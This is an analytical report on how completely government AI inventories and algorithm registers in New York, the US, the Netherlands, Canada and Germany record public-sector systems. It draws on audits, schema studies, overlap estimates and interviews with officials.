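New York State published its first AI inventory on December 30, 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported using AI in a way that could directly affect the public, and they listed 19 programs. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026), a report for the news organization New York Focus, compared the list with state contracts, earlier news reports and agencies' publicity.

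The inventory omitted several known systems. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed tools for checking documents and translating forms, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. Also missing was a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, which the Office of Children and Family Services had publicized. At least seven county social services departments were using AI chatbots that the inventory omitted, although the reporting duty extends to some local bodies that work closely with the state.

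The most informative example is Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring product. Contract records showed that both the State Police and the state's homeland security department use it, but the inventory listed only the department's use. The State Police told Zou that they use it "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations", but did not say whether they had submitted it for review. The two agencies may have read the same definition differently, or the State Police may have asked to keep their entry confidential, but the public inventory doesn't show which.

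The state's technology office had attached a disclaimer that it had not independently validated the disclosures. Its director, Dru Rai, acknowledged at a budget hearing that 19 seemed low and guessed that agencies had withheld some systems for safety or privacy reasons. The office did not say how many agencies had submitted anything. It later gave agencies more documentation and training, and its spokesman defended the state's record on transparency as "extraordinary". In April 2025, after an audit of the state's AI policy, the comptroller's office had predicted that the inventory would miss some uses.

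Zou's method takes few resources and is persuasive, but it finds only systems with some public record. A model built by an agency's own analysts, with no contract or press release, would be missing from the inventory, and the reporter would not find it either. The seven chatbots and the other omissions are therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate the inventory's coverage rate from them.

California's result was more extreme. The state reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in the previous year, despite public controversies over several of its programs, as Zou notes. Every agency could answer without concealing anything and the total could still be zero, if each decides for itself which uses are high-risk and concludes that its own tool merely advises a human official. It is therefore at least as important to check how agencies classify their systems as to check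 the list itself, and that requires seeing the systems they decided not to count.

### Missing and surplus entries in the US federal inventory

In December 2020 an executive order told US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, except for classified or sensitive uses and research and development. In the first outside check, Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, searched for evidence of compliance across more than 200 agencies and found that roughly half or more had not filed an inventory. It could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of all the requirements in the federal AI rules it examined. This method can't distinguish an agency that ignored the order from one that complied but published nothing, though the public sees no inventory in either case.

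The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better access. Its review, published in December 2023, covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had submitted inventories to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office in charge of the exercise, and reported a total of 1,241 uses of AI. They had made 888 of these public, and the other 353 were sensitive or not cleared for release. Two of the other three agencies reported having no uses to list, and the third, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt.

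GAO judged that 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or inaccuracies. Many of the errors made the lists too long. Nine agencies included a total of 277 research and development projects, which the order excluded, so at least 22 percent of the entries should not have been listed. The State Department later removed 15 uses after deciding they were not AI. Four agencies listed some uses twice.

Officials at the US Agency for International Development said that staff had included research projects by mistake. The State Department said it had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had entered "FDA approved" as the stage of a project because none of the form's options fitted and there was no "other". These are mistakes people make when filling in an unfamiliar form, and clearer instructions would prevent most of them.

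GAO credited five agencies, including the Justice Department and the Social Security Administration, with comprehensive information, meaning that they gave complete details for every use they reported, not that they had reported every use. An inventory can contain hundreds of surplus entries and still omit the most important system. The faults GAO listed all concern entries that agencies had submitted, and it gave no count of the systems they had left out.

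An earlier GAO review came closer to measuring what agencies miss. In 2021 it asked federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers about facial recognition, and 20 said they owned or used it. Some of the systems belonged to state or local governments or to companies, and most agencies did not track which of these their employees used. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking them, and ten had complied by November 2023. The gap resembles the one in New York's Department of Buildings. An inventory that starts from what an agency owns will miss tools that belong to someone else, even when the agency's work depends on them.

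President Trump has since rescinded a 2023 executive order on AI, and the Office of Management and Budget has issued new guidance on using and buying AI, GAO reported in 2025. The inventory now has a better reputation than it did in 2023. A policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, told Zou that federal criteria were more robust than New York State's because agencies must consider whether a use could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and then review higher-impact uses further.

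### The Dutch count of 433 systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the central government, compiled the largest list of systems to compare with a register. It chose 70 government organizations because of their effect on citizens and businesses, and asked each to list the AI systems it was using and any it had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 replied. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that they named 433 systems, only 5 percent of which were in the national Algorithm Register.

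*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report in Dutch, breaks that number down. Of the 433 systems, 22 were in the register. Only 120 were in use, while 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The register therefore covered at most 18 percent of the systems in use, and that assumes all 22 registered systems were in use. Agencies didn't have to register all 120. Government policy was to publish AI systems with a significant impact by the end of 2025, and the EU AI Act's registration duty for high-risk systems was due to begin in 2026, though the EU has since postponed it. Nobody knew how many systems agencies should have registered, so the share of those systems in the register couldn't be calculated.

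The count of 433 could also be too low. The organizations compiled their own lists, and the court did not check whether they were correct or complete. The court also left out military and national security systems, as well as AI that officials used on their own initiative.

The government's reply emphasized the uncertainty about which systems agencies had to register. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers to the Dutch lower house, the state secretary for digital affairs argued that the report made it hard to estimate what share of the required entries was missing. For example, UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits, had told the auditors that it was using ten AI systems. Three turned out to be AI components in common office software such as Jira and Trello, which it had since stopped using. UWV used four AI systems in its services to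 clients, and all four were in the register. Its coverage was therefore either complete or at most 40 percent, depending on whether one counts software for internal work.

That is a fair defense of UWV, but the rest of the reply is weaker. Members of parliament asked whether the government could still register every system with a significant impact by the end of 2025. The state secretary answered that all departments had promised to register their high-risk systems by then, which is a narrower commitment. The members also asked about 82 systems used for inspection and enforcement. The high-risk ones would go into the register, but the state secretary could only recommend registering the others.

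The narrower promise depends on agencies classifying their own systems honestly. They had rated only 30 of the 433 systems as high-risk, and the court pointed out that they had an incentive to avoid the label because it brings strict legal duties. The agencies had not assessed the risks of a third of the high-risk systems. When parliament asked how the government would prevent agencies from rating systems too low, the state secretary replied that each agency was responsible for its own classifications and that regulators would supervise them later. A deadline for registering high-risk systems could therefore encourage agencies to classify fewer systems as high-risk.

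The register has still grown quickly. More than 500 organizations had published over 1,300 algorithms by April 2026, according to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the government website Digital Government. The interior ministry hoped to reach 1,600 by the end of the year. These totals aren't comparable with the court's 22, because they include municipalities (Amsterdam moved its own register into the national one in 2025) and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Progress was uneven within central government. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the finance ministry scheduled the tax and customs authorities' algorithms for 2025. The childcare allowance scandal had done most to create demand for the register, but the office that pays that allowance and other benefits would not finish until 2026.

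The Dutch government has also asked its internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries in the register, according to a 2025 letter from the state secretary to the Tweede Kamer. The 2026 article describes the task as finding out how organizations experience the process and how consistently they complete their entries. Both would be useful to know, but an audit of existing entries can't reveal unregistered systems.

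### Legal duties, staff and checks compared

The four governments with usable evidence differ in several ways at once.

| Register | Basis of the duty | Central support | Outside check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | City law, after an earlier mayoral order | Guidance and meetings with agencies | State auditors sampled four agencies | 16 of 23 tools published for 2020; a school tool never reported |
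| New York State | State policy and a 2024 law | Guidance, with more training added later | A journalist compared the list with contracts and news reports | Several known systems missing |
| US federal government | Executive order | Standard form and written instructions | Congress's auditors reviewed the submissions | 15 of 20 inventories flawed; number missing unknown |
| Netherlands | Government policy and promises to parliament | Implementation team, templates and training sessions | National auditors surveyed 70 organizations | 22 of 433 systems registered, though many did not have to be |

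A legal duty seems to help get agencies to file returns. All of New York City's agencies file under Local Law 35, and even those with nothing to report must do so. But the federal order was also binding, and about half the agencies in the Stanford study had filed nothing. New York most likely does better because its technology office has a list of several dozen agencies and spends months each year helping them file, so a missing return is easy to notice.

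Entry counts are weak evidence of whether mandatory registers have better coverage than voluntary ones, because a city with more entries may use more algorithms or define them more broadly. In late 2022, the voluntary registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki each had seven entries, while New York's agencies, which were legally required to report, listed 31 tools. But New York has roughly nine times as many people as Amsterdam, so Amsterdam's register had more entries per resident. The Dutch national register reached 1,300 entries largely through encouragement.

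We also can't tell from these cases whether penalties work, because none of the officials or auditors described any sanction for an agency that leaves a system out. Officials risk an awkward question at a hearing if they forget a tool, but reporting it may attract attention from journalists and campaigners. A fine might change that incentive, although a city that fined its own department would mostly be moving money between budgets. Making officials personally certify that they had searched for systems, and naming the agencies that got it wrong, would probably have more effect.

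The most useful comparison is among the four New York City agencies in the 2023 audit, which had the same reporting duty and the same central office. Child services kept detailed records of its AI, and City & State's account mentions no unreported tool there. The schools kept no such records and failed to report one tool. The Department of Buildings could not describe the tools its inspectors might be using. Four agencies are a tiny sample, and child services may be better run or more accustomed to scrutiny. Still, an agency with a working internal list would plausibly find it easier to get the yearly report right.

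The national and state comparisons can't establish what causes good coverage. Even if each factor (a law, a penalty, central staff and verification) were simply present or absent, the four could combine in 16 ways, and the table has only four governments. These governments also differ in size, in what they count as AI and in how long they have been trying. Their results measure different things, so it isn't possible to rank the governments or explain why some did better than others.

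Auditors who search harder find more omissions, so New York City can look worse than a government that nobody has audited, even if its list is much more complete. A narrow definition can make a register look better, because a state that defines high-risk use strictly enough can report zero systems without omitting any that meet its definition.

A government could get a better answer by choosing a quarter of its agencies at random each year, searching their contracts, licenses and internal systems for unreported tools, and publishing the results. The sample would let it estimate the register's coverage across the whole government. The following year, it could search some of the same agencies again, along with some that had never been inspected. Comparing the two groups would show whether the first search had made agencies report more fully, since both groups would have the same law, definition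 and central office.

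## Studies of what register entries say and leave out

Anyone can usually read or download the entries in a public register, so researchers can study them without an auditor's access to contracts and internal files. The basic method is to list fields, such as purpose, vendor, data sources and appeals, and check which of them the register's schema includes. The researcher then marks each field in every entry as filled in or blank. The first check finds structural omissions and the second finds reporting omissions.

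A blank answer is harder to interpret than a missing field, because the official may have skipped the question, may still be waiting for an answer or may not have had to give one. In their study of the US federal inventory, Das and colleagues therefore sorted answers into six groups: substantive answer, explicit no, not applicable, unknown, withheld and blank. They also read the official instructions to work out which questions each entry had to answer. Their software did not judge content, so it counted both stock phrases and detailed accounts as substantive answers. Judging content requires reading the entries and sorting passages into themes. Besides counting what register entries contained, Pi and colleagues examined British and Chinese policy documents to establish what each register was for.

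### What the schemas ask for

Das and Guha compared registers around the world in the summer of 2026, using 8,368 records that cover 72 countries and come, by their count, from 17 sources. They found 17 national lists, but Australia's, China's and India's offered no data they could download, so they compared the schemas of the other 14 and of two international collections.

Most of the 72 countries appear only in the international collections. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

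Registers use different words for the same thing, so Das and Guha reduced the registers' columns to 23 shared fields. For example, "human review required" and "human intervention" became a single field for human involvement. The table shows, for some of these fields, how many of the 16 sources include them.

| Field | Sources that ask for it |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organization | 16 |
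| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| How to appeal | 1 (US) |

An agency could probably copy the common fields from a project plan. The rare fields are more useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, and an agency can fill them in well only if it has assessed the risks or set up an appeals process. If a register has no field for risks, readers can't tell a system that experts examined for a year from one that nobody examined. Some short schemas still suit their purpose. Singapore's list is a catalog of technology on offer, with nearly half its records from one university, so an appeals field would be of little use there.

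There is no standard international form for a government to copy, and the schemas show no clear sign of becoming more alike. Das and Guha measured the similarity of two schemas by dividing the number of fields they share by the number that appear in either. Two registers with ten fields each, six of them in common, would score 6/14, or 0.43. The average across all pairs was 0.53. Pairs of registers that opened within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and other pairs averaged 0.504, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

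### Longer forms and emptier fields

The US inventory had the broadest schema, with 21 of the 23 fields, but the lowest completion rate. The average field was answered in only 54.9 percent of records. Argentina's list, with five fields, and Singapore's, with eight, had no blanks. Governments seem to face a trade-off between how many fields they include and how completely those fields are filled in.

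The percentages exaggerate this trade-off. A typical US entry has answers to about eleven and a half of 21 questions (54.9 percent), which is more questions than the Argentine or Singaporean forms contain. A government could raise its completion rate by deleting the questions that agencies find hardest, but readers would learn less. The blanks were also concentrated in a minority of fields. Of the 187 combinations of source and field that Das and Guha examined across all sources, 115 had an answer in every record, and only 24 had answers in fewer than half.

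Some of the US blanks were allowed, because in 2025 agencies had to answer the questions about impact assessments and appeals only for deployed "high-impact" uses, meaning those that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. If the 54.9 percent average counts blanks in all the other entries as missing answers, as the low rate for the appeals field suggests, it overstates how much agencies left out. Even among deployed high-impact uses, however, Das and colleagues found that 102 entries (44.9 percent) left the question about potential impacts blank, 94 of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

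Changes in the length of the federal form offer a rough test of the trade-off. The form had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. After the cut in 2025, the share of blank answers about whether an agency or a contractor had developed the system fell from about one in five to under 3 percent. Fixed lists of answers also helped. The share of entries that named the AI technique rose from 44.4 percent in 2023, when agencies used their own words, to 99.3 percent in 2025, when they chose from a list.

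The extra answers often contained less information. An agency that once wrote "convolutional neural network", a kind of model often used on images, could now just choose "computer vision". The share of blank answers about demographic variables fell from 57.6 to 34.5 percent. But the number of entries that named the variables also fell, from 65 to 36, even though the inventory grew from 2,133 entries to 3,611. Other agencies gave a general assurance that their use of such variables complied with the law.

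Some of these changes came from individual departments, so the redesigned form was probably not their main cause. In 2024 the Justice Department left the question about personal information blank in every entry that had to answer it, and in 2025 it left none blank. Veterans Affairs answered the question for nearly all its 2024 entries, but for none of the 159 that Das and colleagues could trace into 2025. Five agencies contribute 58 percent of US records, so one department's habits can noticeably shift the national average. The entries give no reason for either reversal, and learning why would mean asking the staff who wrote them.

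The Dutch register seems to have become more complete as it grew. Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, found that about 55 percent of fields were empty when the register had about 160 algorithms. The description of the human rights impact assessment was blank in 98 percent of entries. In 2026, when the register had 1,507 records, it was about 84 percent complete, according to Das and Guha's figures. The two studies used different lists of fields, so the real improvement may be smaller.

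Asking the hardest questions only about high-impact systems is a sensible way to shorten a form, but it lets an agency avoid those questions by reclassifying a system. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, agencies had moved 44 of them out of the high-impact category. They put 16 in an intermediate category that requires a written justification and 28 in "not high-impact", which requires none. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

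Some of the reclassifications were probably correct, since the definition had changed slightly and an agency may have overestimated a system's impact the first time. Readers can't easily tell which ones were correct, even from the written justifications. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the intermediate category. Agencies also disagreed about PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that someone will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. A frontier registry would have the same weakness if developers decided for themselves which of their models were risky enough to need a full entry.

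### Canada's first federal register

Canada's government released its first AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and sorted their findings under three headings: the technology, the organization around it and the judgment of the people who use it. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations appeared in the register. An absent organization may have no AI, so these figures don't show how complete the register is. New York City avoids this ambiguity by naming the agencies that report having nothing to register.

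The Canadian form includes a question about data sources, but 24.4 percent of entries did not specify them. Many of the others listed only "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint". SharePoint is a Microsoft product for storing and sharing files, so naming it shows where the data are kept but not what they contain or whom they concern.

The register gave similarly little information about vendors' products. Outside vendors had developed 38.1 percent of the systems, and Microsoft alone accounted for 46 systems. The register names the supplier, but entries for products such as Darktrace, used by the Canadian Grain Commission, gave very little information about the data or the users. The researchers accept that security may justify some vagueness. The register also gave few details about how the government protects personal data in systems that run on a vendor's infrastructure.

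The omissions about human judgment matter more because about 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, who are supposed to interpret the results. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to use a system, recognize its mistakes or decide when to overrule it. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags travelers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet the register has almost no information about how officers review the flags, so a traveler can't find out whether a flag automatically leads to further checks or is just one of many factors officers consider.

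Entries also differed in how they treated uncertainty. Some indicated it with words such as "pilot" or "testing". Others emphasized accuracy. One of these described a system that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but did not mention poor-quality images or new kinds of fraud. A third group did not mention possible errors at all, even for tasks such as classifying or summarizing documents, where some mistakes are inevitable.

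The researchers argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment when it should present it as part of a decision that people can contest. This criticism is fair to the schema but less fair to the departments that filled it in. The form covers a system's description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and developer, but it has no field for error rates, staff training or human review. A department could therefore answer every question in full without disclosing any of these. A new form could fix much of this, and Canada could introduce one with the second register, which is due to replace the first by the end of 2026.

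The study's counts are more reliable than its themes. Two people would rarely disagree about whether a data field is blank, but might well disagree about whether a description plays down uncertainty. The first author did the initial coding and the other three discussed it. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree.

### A checklist for two German platforms

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues turned the 2025 proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities", or MaKI) covers AI in public administration. In May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 that were planned, in development or being phased out. The Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) lists 1,305 AI projects and focuses on research and industry. The researchers marked each checklist item "yes",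 "no", "partially" or "no access", using "no access" for anything an outsider can't observe.

MaKI earned a yes for 25 of the 33 items on the information published about systems, and PLS for 23. The results were much less clear on how the platforms review what organizations submit, because the researchers had to answer "no access" for eight of ten items at MaKI and five of ten at PLS. They could try the input form at PLS, which marked some fields as required but accepted any text in them.

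MaKI's 25 items make it look more informative than it is. It has fields for a data protection impact assessment, but these were blank, without explanation, for every system the researchers analyzed. MaKI still got a yes on the checklist for covering the assessment and a "partially" for its result. PLS has no such fields and got a no for both, although readers learn equally little about these assessments from the two platforms. The researchers acknowledge that weighting the items equally is also a problem, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights.

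The checklist is more useful for identifying what to fix in each register than for scoring it. MaKI already has the impact-assessment fields, but officials need to complete them, while PLS would have to add the fields first.

Neither platform appears to require anyone to register. Peljto and colleagues found no systems from the Federal Criminal Police Office or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German police use AI. Similarly, the Canadian researchers did not find Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, listed by name, although it may be in the register under another one. In both cases the researchers noticed the absence only because they had read about the systems elsewhere.

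### Whether an entry is true

A complete entry can still be false. Janssen gives the example of an agency that reports that a person always checks an algorithm's output before issuing a parking fine. The entry would read the same whether that person examines each case or approves every result without looking. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study that took a Dutch entry to ombudsmen and civil society groups, warns that merely declaring a risk assessment may give the public a false sense of security, because the declaration doesn't show how good the assessment was.

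Occasionally an entry contradicts itself. In one Dutch entry, an organization answered no when asked whether its algorithm used the national population register, then wrote in the next column that it did. A reader can tell that one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

Comparing entries across years can also reveal unexplained changes. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security listed both false positives and bias as concerns about its Hurricane Score, which informs how strict the requirements placed on an individual are. It also reported an established process for contesting the result. In 2025 the department mentioned only false positives, dropped country of origin from the listed demographic features and said that the law precluded an appeal. Das and colleagues found no explanation in the inventory. The department may have changed the system, corrected an error or interpreted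 the questions differently. Matching the two entries took work because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. The department has since retired the tool.

### Estimating how many systems are missing

A second list of the same country's systems can give some idea of what a register has missed. Das and Guha compared several national lists with Public Sector Tech Watch, the European Commission's record of AI, blockchain and other emerging technologies in European government. Norway's own list had 179 records, and the Commission's had 65 for Norway. After comparing names, organizations, dates and descriptions, they confirmed that 48 of the Commission's 65, or about 74 percent, were also on Norway's list.

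Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can be applied to the two lists. If the Commission's list were a random sample of Norwegian government AI, Norway's 179 records would cover about 74 percent of the total, because they include 48 of the 65 systems on the Commission's list. The total would then be about 242 systems (179 × 65 / 48). The two lists together contain 196 different systems, so about 46 would be on neither. This estimate and the last column of the table are this report's own calculations from Das and Guha's counts.

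| Country | National list | Commission's list | On both | Share of Commission's list on national list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 74% | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 21% | 565 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 4% | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 5% | 28,131 |

The formula's estimate of 28,000 AI systems in the Dutch government is not credible. The Dutch share of 5 percent happens to match what the national auditors found in 2024, but the register is much larger now and the two lists differ in scope. In the Dutch register, 91 percent of records describe systems in operation, and many are ordinary algorithms rather than AI, while pilots make up 41 percent of the Commission's collection. The formula counts every pilot that the Dutch never meant to register as a system they missed. Norway's list is a catalog of projects, which makes it much more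 similar to the Commission's and probably explains some of the higher overlap.

Missed matches inflate the estimate as well. Das and Guha reviewed 490 possible pairs across all the lists they compared and accepted 81, excluding ambiguous ones. They may have missed systems that had different names on the two lists, or tools that one list combined into a single record. If they had found 18 Dutch matches instead of nine, the Dutch estimate would have halved. Norway's estimate is less sensitive, and six more matches would lower it from 242 to about 215.

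The method also assumes that a system on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here, because the Commission may have taken some of its cases from national lists. Its collection continues the Joint Research Centre's *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021), which the Centre described as incomplete. The Joint Research Centre (2023), which is part of the Commission, said it gathered cases from countries' own repositories, research studies, news articles and a survey. If Commission staff copied 30 of the 48 shared Norwegian systems from Norway's list, only the Commission's other 35 Norwegian records would be independent evidence. Of those, 18 are on the national list, so the estimate would rise from 242 to about 348.

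Copying between lists seems to be common. The second international collection in Das and Guha's study draws on the Policy Innovation Lab's *Catalogue of AI tools in government*, whose South African compilers started from the Commission's data and added examples from elsewhere. Publicity can also increase the overlap, because a well-known chatbot is likely to appear on both lists and an obscure scoring tool on neither. Copying and publicity make the estimate too low, while missed matches and differing definitions make it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

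An audit of randomly chosen agencies would give a much better second list if the auditors searched before consulting the register and matched systems by contract number instead of guessing from names.

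## Interviews and experiments with the people who fill in and read registers

Register entries rarely show why they lack detail, so researchers have interviewed the officials who write them and the auditors and campaigners who might use them. Most of this work comes from the Netherlands, and the samples are small. Interviews can show how a register changes people's work but not how often, and interviewees tend to overstate their own diligence.

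### Nieuwenhuizen's interviews in the Netherlands

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people and analyzed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organizations with algorithms to register. The others came from official oversight authorities and outside watchdogs, the two groups most likely to use the entries.

The results partly supported Cath and Jansen's criticism of the early registers. Public organizations disclosed information selectively, and neither the watchdogs nor oversight authorities found the registers useful. Peljto and colleagues report from the study that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, in which an organization considers whether a system could violate rights such as privacy or equal treatment.

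Municipalities have since improved. In June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed that 195 of 342 municipalities had published an entry. Another 89 had joined without publishing anything and 58 had not joined, so 43 percent had no entries. Small size doesn't fully explain the missing entries. Maastricht and Zwolle, both cities of more than 100,000 people, had published nothing, while the tiny island municipality of Vlieland had one entry.

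Part of the readers' dissatisfaction was about the register's purpose. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) presented interim results from 20 of the interviews. One interviewee recalled that the original goal was to let citizens verify that algorithms did not discriminate unlawfully. The goal had since become "more transparency about algorithms", which the interviewee found too vague to use in deciding what information a register needed.

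Registration had a more promising effect inside the organizations. To complete an entry, civil servants had to consider whether a system was justified, which law permitted it and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a disciplining effect and concludes that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", though not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Completing an entry can help a department discover that its fraud model, for example, has no clear legal basis before the model is challenged in court.

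This is probably the strongest argument for registers, because the benefit doesn't depend on outsiders reading them. However, Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect only "potential", and the evidence for it comes from interviews. Better evidence would be a count of the systems that agencies changed or withdrew because they could not answer the questions.

### How organizations produce their entries

In a related project, van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues studied six Dutch public organizations to see what a register changed internally (*Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, 2024). Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet outline a six-step process in which an organization inventories its algorithms, sorts them by risk, documents each one internally, reviews the record and translates it for its audience, publishes it, and keeps it up to date until the algorithm goes out of use.

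The information usually has to come from several people. Van Vliet's interviewees included legal advisers, project managers, policy makers and ethics advisers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* examined a municipality where officials who commissioned software passed documents to a small algorithm governance team. The team wrote the register entries and could publish only what busy colleagues gave it.

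Registration can stall at the first step because staff don't recognize their own systems as algorithms. *Open Algorithms*, by Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard, draws on their experience as transparency officials in the British and French governments. A French civil servant told them that many agencies answered "we don't have algorithms" because they pictured some kind of super-machine. The civil servant then asked whether the agency had any procedure systematic enough that entering data produced a result that informed an administrative decision. This question works much better for a first inventory than a legal definition does, since staff can answer it by thinking about their own work. The agencies' answers also suggest that some of the omissions auditors find are honest.

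The organizations van Vliet studied also disagreed about what the register was for. Some saw it as an endpoint, while others used it to govern their algorithms. An organization in the second group can ask about legal basis and risk before it pays for a system, when changing plans is still cheap. *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector* (2024), which also drew on six case studies, found that the organizations' practices varied widely and were "rarely mature".

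People involved with registers say the work mainly takes time and expertise. One interviewee told Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet that organizations wanted a register but did not provide the means to do it well or keep it current, so it ended up as "a kind of token gesture". Maintenance is particularly easy to neglect, because a correction two years after a launch doesn't attract the attention that the launch did. Domagala and colleagues add that departments have few positive incentives to do this work, beyond avoiding a scandal. Most of the benefit goes to people other than the staff who fill in the forms.

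### Whether the disciplining effect depends on publication

If the benefit comes from answering the questions, a government could keep the answers private and avoid the trouble of publishing them. This matters for frontier AI because some of the new laws provide for confidential filings. Compact's *Beyond transparency*, an article in a professional magazine, similarly argues that a registry's true value is as a tool for governance and risk management.

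The six-step process offers some support for a private file, because officials document algorithms internally before publication and so have already considered most of the hard questions. Publication can also make the record less informative. The Dutch consumer and markets regulator, ACM, rewords sensitive passages before publishing them, according to Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026). ACM explains how an algorithm works technically but leaves out specific sources and methods, because disclosing them could undermine its supervision of companies.

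But ACM's experience also suggests that publication helps. The regulator already had an internal register, and its officials said the national one prompted them to update and expand it. Registering also made them decide what they counted as an algorithm. The article is government publicity for the register, so a favourable account is to be expected, and the officials may have been responding more to a coming legal duty than to any reader. One interviewee in the Utrecht research did link the discipline directly to visibility, saying it exists so that "people can see that civil servants are doing their job properly".

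A Dutch municipality's unpublished fundamental rights assessment is the best evidence against relying on a private file. The assessment covered Avola, software that applies the rules on welfare benefits and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. Avola's entry in the municipality's public register stated that the assessment was complete but gave no findings. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, municipal staff let researchers read the assessment itself. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations. However, in the field for the municipality's measures of error, someone had written that errors happened but that "no number can be attached" to something so marginal. The municipality was not tracking errors, so it had little basis for calling them marginal.

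An outside reader would probably have challenged that answer. But publication alone might not have produced a better one, since a municipal employee linked such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources. The municipality had published an entry about Avola, but it could satisfy the public form by writing "yes", and publishing the entry did not improve the assessment behind it.

A private file would therefore probably preserve much of the disciplining effect, provided that someone with authority reads it and can send it back. If nobody reads the answers, a rushed official has little reason to write good ones, whether the file is public or private. The Dutch interviews can't separate the effect of publication from that of answering the questions, because the organizations were preparing entries for a public register. A government could test this by randomly assigning departments either to publish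 their entries or to send the same form to an auditor, then comparing how many systems each group altered or withdrew.

### What is known about readers

Officials who worked on open data, government data sets published for anyone to reuse, had already learned that publishing something doesn't create an audience for it. Domagala and colleagues describe an early "build it and they will come" attitude, in which governments cared more about the number of data sets than their quality. The same thing happened with algorithms in 2016, when France released the source code of its university admissions algorithm as scanned PDFs, so programmers had to retype the code before they could analyze it.

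French law later required agencies to explain their algorithms, but few people requested information about them or filed appeals. The officials thought people were more likely to be unaware of the algorithms than satisfied with them. They also cited the difficulty of obtaining redress and the lack of systematic sanctions. People have little reason to study an algorithm if they doubt that a complaint will change anything.

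Direct figures on readership are hard to find, partly because governments count entries rather than readers. The Dutch Algorithm Register's dashboard shows the number of entries month by month and how many each municipality has contributed, but not the number of visitors.

In the summer of 2025, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation held sessions at four Queens library branches to hear from the public. Each drew 10 to 30 people, in a city of more than eight million. The office then revised its form to ask agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about how autonomously each tool works, how often staff use it and where the public can learn more. The meetings took little effort for five improvements to the form, but people who choose to spend time discussing government algorithms are not typical residents. The revised form still had no field for error rates or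 appeals.

The British government used a more intensive method. It commissioned the consultancy BritainThinks to hold discussions with members of the public, who knew little about government algorithms at first, gradually learned about them, and then helped design a prototype disclosure standard. The resulting report put information into tiers, with basic facts such as a tool's purpose in the first. The findings show what people want once they have had time and help to think about the subject, which visitors who come to a register from a search engine have not had.

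*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* tested an actual entry with better-prepared readers. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people who worked for a municipal ombudsman (which mediates disputes between residents and the city), and two who worked for civil society organizations. Six of them attended three-hour workshops, where each received a large printed diagram of Avola and the bodies responsible for it, drawn mostly from the register entry, and marked what was missing or unclear. The researchers then combined the six diagrams to work out how the system could fail.

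The entry raised more questions than it answered for the ombudsman and civil society staff. It emphasized that a caseworker always makes the final decision, but one participant pointed out that it couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker might be short of time, or might hesitate to overrule the software because that means writing a justification for quality assurance staff to check. The researchers used this to construct a possible failure in which a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, Avola recommends a refusal, the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", and the applicant wrongly loses benefits.

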